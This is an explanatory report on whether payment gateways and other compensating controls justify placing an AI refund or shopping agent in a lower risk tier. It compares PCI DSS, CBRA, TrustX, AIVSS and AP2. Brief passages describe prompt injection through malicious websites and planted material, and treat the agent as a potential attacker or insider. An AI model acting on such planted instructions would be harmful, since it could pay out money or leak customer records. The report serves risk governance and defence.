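# Payment Validation and Other Compensating Controls as Grounds for a Lower AI Risk Tier

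## What does it mean to lower an AI agent's risk tier because of a control?

An AI risk tier is the class an organisation assigns to an AI system to decide how much testing, approval and monitoring it needs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, and one that can pay out money would normally be placed in the top tier. Some organisations place such an agent lower because a separate system checks every payment before it executes. Often that system is the payment gateway, the service that receives a payment request, checks it and passes it to the processor and the card network. The gateway is one example of a validator, which is any system downstream of the agent that can refuse a payment before it executes, whether a payment company or the organisation runs it.

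The argument for a lower tier is that if the agent makes an error, the validator will stop it, so the agent needs less scrutiny. Whether this is right depends partly on the validator and partly on what a tier is for.

### What a tier brings with it

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, set out three tiers for agents that organisations build for themselves. Agents in tier 1, the least risky, get documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Typical controls in tier 2 are boundaries on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. Tier 3 can mean validation by a third party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and approval by the board before deployment. (Other schemes number from the riskiest end. "Higher" always means riskier here, whatever the number.)

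The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) takes much the same approach. The alliance, an industry body for cloud security, keeps a catalogue of more than 240 control objectives for AI, and a system's tier determines how many of them apply and how strictly. Low-risk systems get lightweight controls, medium-risk systems enhanced monitoring, and high-risk systems full-scale governance. The alliance grades systems because it thinks a single checklist would under-protect the dangerous ones and overburden the harmless ones.

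Financial regulators have adopted the same principle without prescribing the tiers. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026 covering all financial institutions and all AI technologies. The guidelines take effect a year later, and institutions are to apply them in proportion to risk. In the United States, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators in April 2026, ties the rigour of testing and validation to how much a model matters to the bank. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and the definition of a "model" excludes most software that simply follows fixed rules, so the guidance covers neither a refund agent nor the fixed-rule gateway in front of it. The regulators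 expect banks to decide through their own risk management what controls such systems need.

A refund agent that moves from tier 3 to tier 2 of the TrustX framework may reach customers without third-party validation or board approval. In that framework, "third-party validation" means an outside party's examination of the agent, not the validation of payments. The organisation saves money and perhaps months of time, but it also learns less about how the agent behaves. That loss is easy to overlook if people ask only whether the payments are safe.

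### Inherent risk, residual risk and raw capability

Inherent risk is the risk before any controls are counted, and residual risk is what remains after them. Auditors and banks have long used both terms, which are now also applied to AI. In a 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommended that the owner of an AI deployment set out its inherent risk, controls, testing and residual risk. It also recommended that a function separate from development and operation then challenge the classification. The proposed version of the Singapore guidelines also had firms assess both kinds of risk, each based on impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on the system, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

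The Federal Reserve guidance uses "inherent risk" differently. There, a model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits. The amount of business that depends on the model is a separate factor, called "exposure". A simple, well-understood model that guides decisions about billions of dollars could have low inherent risk in the regulators' sense but high inherent risk in the ordinary sense. A bank that uses the term for its AI tiers needs to say which sense it means.

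Raw capability is a narrower idea, covering only what the agent could do with its tools and credentials if nothing downstream stopped it. Suppose an agent holds a credential that would let it send any sum to any card. Its raw capability is the same whether it makes a mistake once in ten requests or once in a million. Its inherent risk differs greatly between the two cases, because risk depends on how likely the harm is as well as how large.

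A limit on an agent's capability can look much like a control. If the refund tool has no field for a destination card, the agent cannot even request a payment to a stranger, and its raw capability is smaller. If the tool has the field but the gateway rejects any card except the original one, the agent still has the capability and a control restrains it. Customers would notice no difference while the gateway works, but the second arrangement depends on it continuing to work, and only the second raises the question of whether a control should lower a tier.

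### Compensating controls in payment card security

People who argue for the lower tier often call the validator a "compensating control". The term has a precise meaning in payment card security. The industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, has used it since at least 2009, when a revision corrected the wording of an example on the compensating controls worksheet. PCI DSS applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect its security. The current version is 4.0.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Work on a successor began only in June 2026, with the Council's *Request for Comments*.

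An organisation may use a compensating control under PCI DSS only if it cannot meet a requirement as written, because of a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint. The typical case, in the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, is a legacy system that nobody can update. Two of the council's staff, O’Connor and Bloomfield, in *All About INFI*, rule out some tempting excuses: pleasing customers is a convenience and not a constraint, and poor planning is no valid reason either. Given a real constraint, the substitute must still satisfy these conditions:

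- It meets the intent and the rigour of the original requirement.
- It gives a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the original requirement was there to address.
- It goes "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements.
- It deals with any additional risk that comes from not following the original requirement.
- It works now and in future. It cannot make up for a task that the organisation failed to do two quarters ago.

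People are most likely to misapply the "above and beyond" condition, which the standard explains with passwords. Administrators' passwords must be encrypted in transit so that nobody can read them. An organisation that sends them unencrypted cannot count complex passwords or lockout after failed attempts as compensating controls, because PCI DSS already requires both for passwords and neither protects against interception. A safeguard may count if the standard requires it in another area but not for the item under review. A combination of existing and new measures may also count. For instance, if a vendor has not yet released a security update, a company might isolate the vulnerable part of its network, restrict which devices can reach it and monitor all traffic to it.

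The organisation records its case on a worksheet with six entries: the constraint, the definition of the compensating control, the objective of the original control and the one the substitute meets, any added risk, how the organisation validated and tested the substitute, and how it will maintain it. An assessor must re-evaluate the control at each annual assessment, and the PCI Security Standards Council warns that a control that works in one environment will not work in all of them. The Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, bars assessors from assessing any control they helped to design or implement.

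The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more briefly in *compensating controls*, as security and privacy controls that an organisation uses in place of those in a baseline and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". A baseline is a standard set of controls for systems of a given sensitivity. The older definitions collected in NIST's *compensating security control* name the low, moderate and high baselines. An organisation with a system on the high baseline may replace one of its controls with another of comparable strength, but the system stays on the high baseline and every other control in that baseline still applies.

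### From replacing a safeguard to requiring less

Under PCI DSS and NIST, a compensating control replaces one missing safeguard and is supposed to keep the overall level of protection the same. In the argument for a lower tier, the organisation instead cites a safeguard as a reason to do less of something else, such as outside testing or senior approval. Because both uses have the same name, the second can seem as credible as the first without meeting the same conditions.

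If the PCI DSS conditions are still applied to the refund case, the gateway has trouble meeting them. Usually no constraint prevents the organisation from commissioning the outside examination; it would just prefer not to pay for it or wait for it. The gateway also does not match the intent of the examination well. An outside examination is a way to find out how the agent behaves, including in situations its builders did not foresee, whereas a gateway limits the losses from some of that behaviour. And if the gateway already checked every refund when human staff issued them, it is hard to call the check "above and beyond". A new cap that the organisation adds for the agent has a better claim to meeting that condition.

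The PCI DSS "customized approach" lets organisations choose a different way to meet a requirement, and it is closer in spirit to tiering. The organisation must still meet the requirement's stated objective, analyse the risk, test its own control and keep evidence that it works. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends this approach only for organisations with mature risk management.

The tiering argument may still be valid, because PCI DSS has no authority over how a company ranks its AI systems, and a company may reasonably decide that a well-guarded agent needs less attention than an unguarded one. But using the phrase does not by itself justify a lower tier. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* say that using AI does not remove the need to meet any applicable requirement. They suggest limiting how much an AI system can spend, how often and with which merchant, to "further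 reduce risk" in addition to meeting the requirements. They also advise organisations to consider the AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats.

### A refund agent, and five premises

The figures in this example are invented. A retailer's customer-service agent issues 100,000 refunds a year, averaging $40 each, for a total of $4 million. The gateway refuses any refund that exceeds the original charge or goes to a different card. A separate rule caps each refund at $200 and the day's total at $15,000. Both caps are hard limits, meaning the agent cannot change them. On an average day the agent pays out just under $11,000 in about 274 refunds, so the daily cap leaves some room for busy days, but not much.

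Schemes differ on which tier this agent would start in, before the gateway is considered. The TrustX framework gives its highest score to "full transaction execution authority", and one such score is enough for tier 3. The Cloud Security Alliance uses a very similar system, a support chatbot that issues refunds or discounts by preset rules, as an example of medium risk. It reasons that the company might lose some money or have to placate a customer, but could put things right afterwards. That rating is based mostly on how bad the mistakes would be. It does not depend on a validator catching them, although the preset rules presumably help to keep them small.

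Suppose that the retailer starts from the top tier and wants to move the agent down one. Its case needs five premises.

1. **The validator sees every payment.** All the money that the agent can give away has to pass through the gateway and the caps. If the agent can also issue gift cards through another tool, the premise is false.
2. **The validator catches the errors that matter.** The gateway and the caps stop refunds that are too large, that go to the wrong card or that add up to too much in a day. Those have to be the errors that would do serious harm.
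3. **The validator does not fail together with the agent.** A shared cause is one fault or manipulation that makes the agent err and also makes the validator miss the error. A wrong purchase price in an order record that both systems read would be one.
4. **The agent cannot alter or avoid the validator.** It has no credential that would let it raise the $200 cap, and it has no way to pay around the gateway.
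5. **The validator stays in place.** A tier may stand for a year or more. If someone raises the daily cap for the holiday season and forgets to lower it again, the tier rests on a control that no longer exists in the form that people approved.

The retailer needs all five. A gateway is little use if it checks the wrong things or if the agent can pay by another route.

Even together, the premises establish only that the residual risk from refunds is low. To justify a lower tier, the retailer has to assume that the tier should follow residual risk instead of inherent risk, which is disputed. It also has to account for everything else the agent does, because a tier covers the whole agent. This one reads customers' records and writes to them all day, and none of that activity passes through a payment gateway.

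## How do current tiering schemes give credit for a control?

Whether the gateway can lower the refund agent's tier depends a good deal on which scheme the retailer uses. None of the three tiering schemes below has an entry for a payment gateway, so the scorer has to decide where it belongs, if anywhere. A framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a scoring system for security vulnerabilities are useful for comparison because they treat controls as a separate item. The refund agent's scores are invented, like the rest of the example, but follow each scheme's wording.

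### CBRA: four scores multiplied together

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released CBRA on 12 November 2025, after its council of chief information security officers had developed it. The formula is:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system can act without human approval. Permission covers what it can read, write, execute or delegate. Impact is the most harm it could plausibly do in one bad event. The scheme's text mentions a five-point scale, but its scoring table and worked examples use only three values (1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high). On that scale, the product of the four scores runs from 1 to 81.

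A payment validator can lower a system's autonomy score. The middle score is for systems that take bounded actions "with approvals, rate limits, or policy constraints", and the Cloud Security Alliance tells scorers to go lower where there are "real, enforced guardrails". Its examples include extra approval for sensitive actions, narrowly scoped tools, rollbacks, and circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong. A gateway that refuses any refund above the original charge is plainly a policy constraint, though the list doesn't name it.

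The retailer can also claim credit for the same gateway under impact. A low impact score means that isolation, rate limits and easy rollback keep any single event small, and the retailer's $15,000 daily cap is one such limit. Rate limits therefore appear under two of the four factors. Because CBRA multiplies the factors, the final score depends on whether the retailer takes the credit once or twice.

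Suppose the agent starts with a score of 3 on every factor. The alliance tells scorers to raise criticality for certain functions, including payments. The agent acts without approval and writes to live systems, and its credential would let it send any sum to any card.

| Credit for the gateway and caps | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
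| Autonomy only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Impact only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 18 |

Nothing in CBRA forbids crediting one control with lowering both autonomy and impact. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since the two factors measure different things and one control can change both. But the alliance defines impact as the harm that is possible "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", so a guardrail that lowers autonomy has, by definition, already lowered impact to some degree. The double credit is easier to defend if a different mechanism justifies each reduction. The retailer could cite the gateway's refund rules for autonomy and the daily cap for impact.

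Even so, an impact score of 1 is hard to justify. The alliance divides impact into four layers: data that leaks or gets corrupted, systems that stop working, bad decisions at scale, and lasting damage to shared knowledge or other models. The gateway and the caps limit only some of the bad decisions, and they do nothing to prevent a potentially large leak of customers' records. With an impact score of 2 the product is 36, and with 3 it is back to 54.

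The Cloud Security Alliance publishes no cut-offs between its tiers, so it is unclear whether a score of 36 is high or medium. It offers only two scored examples, a tool that suggests marketing content (a product of 1, low risk) and an agent that can change access policies on live systems (high risk). The second example's scores are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the printed product is 48. The alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview from about two weeks before the release, also has 48. No combination of scores on the three-point scale gives 48, because the highest possible products are 81, 54 and 36. A five-point scale can give 48, for example as 4 × 4 × 3 × 1, so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft, though this is a guess.

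The slip matters because the example is the closest thing CBRA has to a threshold. A refund agent given credit only for autonomy has the same four scores as the access-policy agent, so by that comparison it is still high risk. To have any claim to the medium tier, the retailer also needs the reduction in impact, which is the weaker of the two reductions.

The chatbot could also get a medium rating without any credit for the gateway. The alliance gives no factor scores for its medium-risk refund chatbot, but a scorer who agrees that such mistakes can be corrected might give impact an initial score of 2. Criticality might also be a 2 if human staff could take over refunds during an outage, since the alliance gives its middle criticality score to systems with workable fallbacks. The product is then 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 before the scorer counts any controls. These initial judgements can change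 the result about as much as the gateway does.

CBRA also applies controls after the rating. In one of the alliance's examples, a financial firm rates a trading agent as high risk and then applies the strict controls for that rating, which might include requiring human sign-off for trades above a certain amount. The alliance wants high-risk agents to have "strong deterministic constraints on actions". A hard limit can therefore lower a rating, but it is also one of the controls required for a high rating. If the retailer counts its caps first and gets a medium rating, it may no longer have to keep the caps that lowered the rating.

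The alliance partly guards against this. It wants organisations to re-score a system at each renewal and after any material change, and to require data proving that the controls are in use. It also advises them to keep the four separate scores and record the reason for each, because two systems with the same total can carry different risks. In this case, a reviewer who sees only the total of 18 cannot tell that a gateway lowered two of the scores.

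### The TrustX framework: one 3 is enough

The framework from Liu and colleagues works on the opposite principle, that good scores should never cancel a bad one. It has twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3:

- autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling (whether errors build on each other over time) and action authority
- system reach, blast radius, persistence (how much the agent remembers) and reversibility
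- control over other agents, data sensitivity, aggregation risk (harm from combining data) and the routes by which data can leave

Liu and colleagues put an agent in tier 3 if any of its scores is 3 or if it has the highest of five autonomy levels, at which users can only watch. Otherwise, the agent is in tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and in tier 1 only if every score is 1. They also calculate an average and set a boundary at 1.5, but the average cannot change the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out tier 1.

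Liu and colleagues write that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". On that view, a retailer cannot use a gateway to offset its agent's authority to pay. The framework considers controls only after the tier is assigned. Its publisher, the Responsible AI Institute, describes the order as classifying the risk, then determining the controls, then validating them with evidence. The form has a checkbox for financial transaction processing, but ticking it affects only which controls the framework recommends, not the tier.

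This makes one of the framework's own examples puzzling. Liu and colleagues scored a typical agent of each kind, including a "transaction agent" like those companies use for purchasing, payments and claims. They gave it a 2 for autonomy, persistence and data sensitivity, and a 1 for the other nine dimensions. The total is 15 and the average is 1.25, which puts the agent in tier 2.

Several of those 1s do not fit the rubric. For action authority, a 1 means "read-only or advisory", and full power to execute transactions is a 3. For reversibility, a 1 means every action is fully reversible. The transaction agent has the same action authority score as an assistant that answers questions from company documents and an autocomplete tool for programmers, and its total is only one point higher than theirs.

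If action authority goes back to 3, the total becomes 17 and the average 1.42. The average is still under 1.5, but the single 3 puts the agent in tier 3. One score can therefore decide whether a payment agent is in the middle tier or the top one. Another of the framework's examples, a decision support system, has the same total and average and is in tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the score of 1. One possible reason is the downstream validator. If another system has to approve every payment, a scorer might think of the agent as only proposing payments, which is close to advisory. Liu and colleagues may instead have been imagining an agent that recommends purchases for a person to approve, or the score may be a mistake. They call the scores illustrative. They also call tier 2 arguably the lowest tier for any customer-facing transaction agent, and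 expect that extra features would easily push such an agent into a higher tier.

A scorer who did have a gateway in mind could enter the same 1, and later readers of the form would not know why. The framework has no rule for crediting a control, but a scorer can still take one into account when scoring a dimension. Liu and colleagues list the subjectivity of scoring as a main limitation and hope that detailed rubrics will reduce it.

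To get a lower tier, the retailer would need to interpret several of the rubric's dimensions loosely. Even if the scorer accepts the gateway as a reason to lower action authority, the agent still deals with the public, and the rubric gives a "public-facing" blast radius a 3. If an outside company runs the gateway, using it arguably means the agent reaches a third-party system, which also scores a 3. Nobody supervises the refunds in real time, so autonomy is probably a 3 too. On a literal reading, the agent stays in tier 3 however good the gateway is.

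### Recursive Governance: a score with no term for controls

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scheme for financial institutions in which tier 1 is the riskiest. The score behind it is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, the greatest potential harm from an output that is wrong or induced by an attacker, scored from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool has a weight of 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer.

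The highest possible R is 38. Tier 1 starts at 28.5 (75% of the maximum) and tier 2 at 15.2 (40%). Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate the scheme with a simulation of 17 invented agents. They chose the cap of 20 for that simulation and expect a real institution to set its own cap from operational data.

The formula has no term for controls. T counts the agent's registered tools, so a wire-transfer tool has a weight of 5 whether or not a gateway checks the transfers. A depends on human oversight, which an automated gateway does not provide. Removing a tool or adding human approval would lower the score, but there is no obvious way for a software validator to do so.

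Oddly, installing the gateway does not change the refund agent's score. The agent's impact might be scored as 9, because its credential is powerful, and its autonomy as 5. It has a refund tool (5), a tool that writes to customers' records (2.5) and one that reads them (0.5), so T is 8. R is then 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 8 = 30.2, which is tier 1. If the scorer decided that refunds were reversible, because the retailer could sometimes charge the customer again, R would fall by one point and the tier would stay the same.

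Now suppose that an employee reads through the day's refunds every evening. Narayanan and Nagaraj give that kind of oversight an autonomy score of 3, so R falls to 19.4 and the agent moves to tier 2. The employee sees each refund only after the money has gone, whereas the gateway stops bad refunds beforehand, yet only the employee's review lowers R. This is partly defensible, because a person may notice a pattern that no fixed rule covers, and the score is supposed to capture what the agent could do, not what usually happens. But it seems generous to move the agent a whole tier for a log review when a hard limit earns no credit.

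The one gap is in the impact score, because "maximum potential harm" leaves open whether to assume that the caps work. If the business owner assumes they do and enters a 5, R becomes 18.2 and the agent is in tier 2. The chief risk officer or a delegate has to countersign the value, so at least two people would have to accept it. However, the benchmarks do not support this assumption, because they are based on human involvement and do not mention automatic limits. An agent scores 10 if it has direct write access to a trading system or a credit decision engine and no human confirmation, and 5 if its recommendations go to a human decision-maker. Human confirmation can therefore lower both I and A, which is the same double credit that CBRA allows for guardrails.

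Narayanan and Nagaraj handle the agent's current condition separately from its tier, which they call "a static property of the agent's design". Each agent also has a status. It must pass a set of behavioural tests before it may run, and the system blocks it if an agent it depends on has failed. A second score adds 15 points for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one, and nothing lowers it. In the simulation, one failure raised an alerting agent's score from 16.4 to 36.4 and blocked it, though it remained in tier 2. A bank using this design could require a working gateway before the agent may run, without changing its tier.

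### GovTech: residual risk as a step of its own

Khoo, Foo and Lee developed a framework that keeps the first judgement of risk apart from the judgement after controls. It does not produce a tier. GovTech's *For AI Developers*, from Singapore's government technology agency, sets out four steps for a development team:

1. List what the system can do.
2. Score each resulting risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, and keep the ones above a threshold.
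3. Choose controls for those risks.
4. Assess the residual risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls as a starting point. GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* says each control should either limit how bad a failure can be or make the failure less likely. The retailer's $200 cap limits the size of a loss, while its rule against paying a different card mostly makes a failure less likely. Sorting controls this way requires the retailer to state what each part of its validator is for, which a single lower score in CBRA does not.

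GovTech gives no template for the last step because, it says, too much depends on the use case. Its worked example is a fact-checking system of six agents, in which six risks scored high enough to need controls under a 3 × 3 threshold. One risk, that malicious websites could plant instructions for the system to follow, scored 4 × 5. The team chose controls, including filters on incoming text, and then described three residual risks in prose. It wrote that attack techniques keep evolving and that it could not rely on the controls to stop them completely, so it would also monitor the system for unusual activity. The team recorded these doubts alongside the controls and left the original 4 × 5 score unchanged.

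Controls can still affect the first score despite the order of the steps. One risk in the example was that someone might plant false facts in the system's knowledge base. The team scored it 3 × 2, noting that the system's cross-checks against web sources offer some protection. That score was below the threshold, so the team never had to consider how the cross-checks could fail. A retailer could easily do the same. If it scores oversized refunds as unlikely because the gateway stops them, it will never reach the step where it has to examine the gateway. To prevent this, the team has to score the risk as if there were no gateway, but the instructions do not tell teams to do so.

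### AIVSS: a stated discount with a floor

The most explicit credit for controls is in the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. AIVSS scores one vulnerability at a time, so its result is not a tier for the whole agent. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The calculation has two parts:

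uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of ten agent features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base is the flaw's severity, scored from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the standard system for rating flaws in ordinary software. The ten features include autonomy, tools and memory, and each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier depends on whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, and its default is 0.97.

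A validator gets credit through the mitigation factor, which is 1.00 if mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. To count as strong, a mitigation must be validated, consistently enforceable under real conditions and, where applicable, "fail-closed". A gateway fails closed if it refuses payments whenever its own checks aren't working. The default is 1.00 because OWASP considers mitigations for agents to be often incomplete, unvalidated or easy to bypass. An organisation must therefore show that its mitigations qualify for a lower factor, a requirement that neither CBRA nor the TrustX framework states as definitely.

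OWASP set the floor at 0.67 because it thinks no mitigation can fully remove the risk from an unpredictable agent. The designers chose the number by agreement, not from data, and expect to revise it as organisations report results. In AIVSS, scores from 9.0 are critical, from 7.0 high and from 4.0 medium. A strong mitigation lowers even a maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with a strong mitigation can rate above medium. In OWASP's first worked example, an attacker makes an agent misuse its code-generation tools, and the score without mitigation is 9.9. A strong mitigation would lower it to 6.6, from critical to medium, and a partial one to 8.2.

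Guardrails can lower the score a second time through the ratings of the agent's features, since tightly restricted tools count as 0.5 instead of 1. But the formula keeps this second reduction small for severe flaws. With a base score of 8.3, cutting two feature ratings from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score by less than 0.2.

An organisation can also leave the discount out on purpose. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used an older version of AIVSS to score 48 threats to AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. They set the mitigation factor to 1.0 throughout to rank the inherent risk. AP2 relies on mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. One threat, in which an attacker plants misleading material in what the agent reads before anyone signs the mandate, scored 7.2. With the same base and feature total, the current formula gives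 about 9.4 without mitigation and 6.3 with strong mitigation, although the two versions define the features slightly differently. Anyone comparing two scores therefore needs to know the version as well as the mitigation factor.

Scoring one threat at a time helps with the retailer's question because the gateway may be a strong mitigation against refunds that exceed the original charge but no mitigation against a customer who lies about a missing parcel. AIVSS would give those two threats different factors. A tier has to cover both, so a scorer who is thinking of the first may wrongly credit the gateway with mitigating the second.

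OWASP also warns that the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning, so going from 5 to 6 is not the same change in risk as going from 9 to 10. The warning applies at least as well to CBRA. Its scores come from multiplying rough ratings, so the 78% drop from 81 to 18 does not measure how much risk the gateway removes, though a retailer might be tempted to report it that way.

### Which schemes count the gateway

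AIVSS and the GovTech framework credit controls explicitly, AIVSS with a number and the GovTech framework in prose. CBRA's text states that guardrails lower the autonomy score, but the scorer decides by how much and whether they also lower the impact score. In the TrustX framework, any credit depends on how the scorer interprets the dimensions, and the form does not record it. Recursive Governance gives no credit for a software validator, unless the business owner allows for it in the impact score without saying so.

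A company could therefore get the tier it wants by choosing its scheme, without changing the agent or the gateway. A "medium risk" label from someone else is also hard to interpret. If a vendor offers the retailer a refund agent with that rating, the retailer needs to find out whether the vendor assumed a gateway, and whether the retailer's own gateway does the same job.

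## What does a payment validator check, and what can it not see?

A validator can check a payment only against the data it receives, and payment messages contain little besides an amount, an account and a merchant. Suppose a customer tells the retailer's agent that a $40 parcel never arrived, and the agent decides to issue a refund. Several systems handle the refund before the customer's bank credits it, and most have no information about the parcel.

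### One refund, from tool call to settlement

The agent starts a refund with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its fields, which here are the identifier of the original charge, the amount and perhaps a reason. The call goes first to a policy engine, software that uses fixed rules to allow or deny the call before it runs. If the engine allows the call, the refund goes to the gateway and then through the card system.

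| Stop | Who runs it | What arrives | What it tests | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | The retailer or its software vendor | The tool call, the agent's identity, any retailer records that someone has connected | Whether this agent may issue refunds, the form of the fields, the $200 and $15,000 caps | Yes |
| Gateway | Usually a payment company | The charge identifier and the amount | Whether the charge exists, how much of it is left to refund, whether the card is the original one | Yes |
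| Processor and the retailer's bank | A payment company and a bank | The merchant account, a card reference, the amount | Whether the account is active and has enough money, whether refunds have suddenly risen | Yes, or it can hold the refund |
| Card network | Visa, Mastercard or a rival | The card, the merchant, the amount, the type of transaction | The format of the message and whether both banks take part | Yes, mostly for technical faults |
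| Issuing bank | The customer's bank | Much the same message | Whether the card account is open and can take a credit | In many cases |

The banks then settle with each other, usually within a few days.

The daily cap is harder to enforce than the cap on a single refund, because the policy engine has to keep a running total. A rule that checks each call separately would allow a thousand refunds of $40. The policy engine is also the only stop that could check the parcel's status. If someone connects it to the carrier's tracking records and writes a rule, it can refuse a refund for a parcel marked as delivered.

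The gateway has its own record of the original sale, so it does not need to rely on the agent's figure. It can also block a refund on a charge that the customer has already disputed, so that the retailer doesn't return the same money twice. Some gateways allow "unreferenced" refunds, which are credits not tied to an earlier sale, and the retailer's rule against paying a different card matters most for these. Many gateways store a reason for the refund, such as "duplicate" or "requested by customer", without checking whether it is true.

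Of the five stops in the chain, only the policy engine and the gateway examine a single $40 refund on behalf of the retailer, which loses the money. The processor and the retailer's bank mostly care whether the retailer can cover its refunds. The issuing bank protects the cardholder, its customer, when they make a purchase, but it has little reason to object to a refund because the cardholder receives the money.

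### Card checks and fraud scores

When an agent buys something, the issuing bank checks the card number, expiry date, security code and, in some countries, the billing address. It also confirms the account has enough money or credit. Software then gives the payment a fraud score, which estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent based on factors such as the amount, the merchant, the device, the location and the card's recent history. Several purchases within a few minutes will usually raise the score. If the score is too high, the bank declines the payment or asks the cardholder to confirm it.

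Most of these checks test whether the cardholder is the one paying. They work less well when the cardholder has given the card details to an agent. The device and browsing pattern may belong to the agent's operator, which can make a legitimate purchase look odd. A mistaken purchase can also have every detail correct.

In November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore, said that a financial institution cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). He advised consumers not to give agents their login details. The authority plans a common "know your agent" protocol, which would give institutions information on who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is.

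### Tokens that limit where an agent can spend

A consumer who gives an agent a card number gives it access to the whole credit line. A token is a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, a token has a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time and a single checkout session. It also works with only one merchant, so a thief who copied it could not spend it in another shop.

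The card networks have built similar systems. Mastercard's version is called Agent Pay. In March 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced the first live transaction in Singapore, in which an agent booked a ride to Changi Airport. By late October, the company wanted shopping agents to use tokenised versions of the cards that consumers had already chosen, according to *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But the volume of AI-driven purchases was still low (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*), so the networks have little experience of what goes wrong.

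A token limits how much an agent can spend but not which goods it buys. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent that stays within the limit on a company card may still buy things it had no permission to buy. Suppose a company gives its agent a $500 token, valid at one office supplier, to buy printer paper. The agent could spend $400 on headphones, and the bank would see nothing wrong because it normally receives the supplier's name and the total but no list of items.

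These tokens do not help with the refund agent, because it makes no purchases. The nearest equivalent is a gateway credential that permits only refunds against existing charges. Replacing the agent's current credential with this one would reduce its raw capability.

### AP2: signed evidence of what the user agreed to

With Google's AP2, each party to a purchase receives signed evidence of what the user approved, in addition to a limited token. The first version appeared in 2025 and dealt mainly with purchases that the user stays to approve. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Aviv and colleagues, and added purchases in the user's absence as well as defences against replay, the reuse of an old authorisation. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles:

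- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The **merchant** supplies the checkout, a record of the items and prices, and is responsible for its accuracy.
- The **credential provider** holds the user's payment details and releases a credential for a particular purchase.
- The **merchant's payment processor** takes the payment.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

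The specification assumes that the shopping agent runs on a language model and treats it as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other three roles may use one to communicate, but every role must validate in deterministic code, which gives the same answer for the same input. A persuasive message from the agent should therefore not affect whether a signature or a price passes.

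One company may fill several or all of the five roles, and whoever fills a role may delegate its checks to someone else. A purchase that passes the merchant's, the credential provider's and the processor's checks may therefore have been checked by only one company's software.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers how the user is paying. Each has an open form, which sets out constraints for a future purchase, and a closed form, which approves one finished purchase. If the user is present, only the closed forms are necessary:

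1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates. Both include a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. The trusted surface displays the mandates and the user approves them.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate, as does the card network if one is involved, and the agent receives a payment token.
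5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the record it signed. Its processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts, including for purchases they reject.

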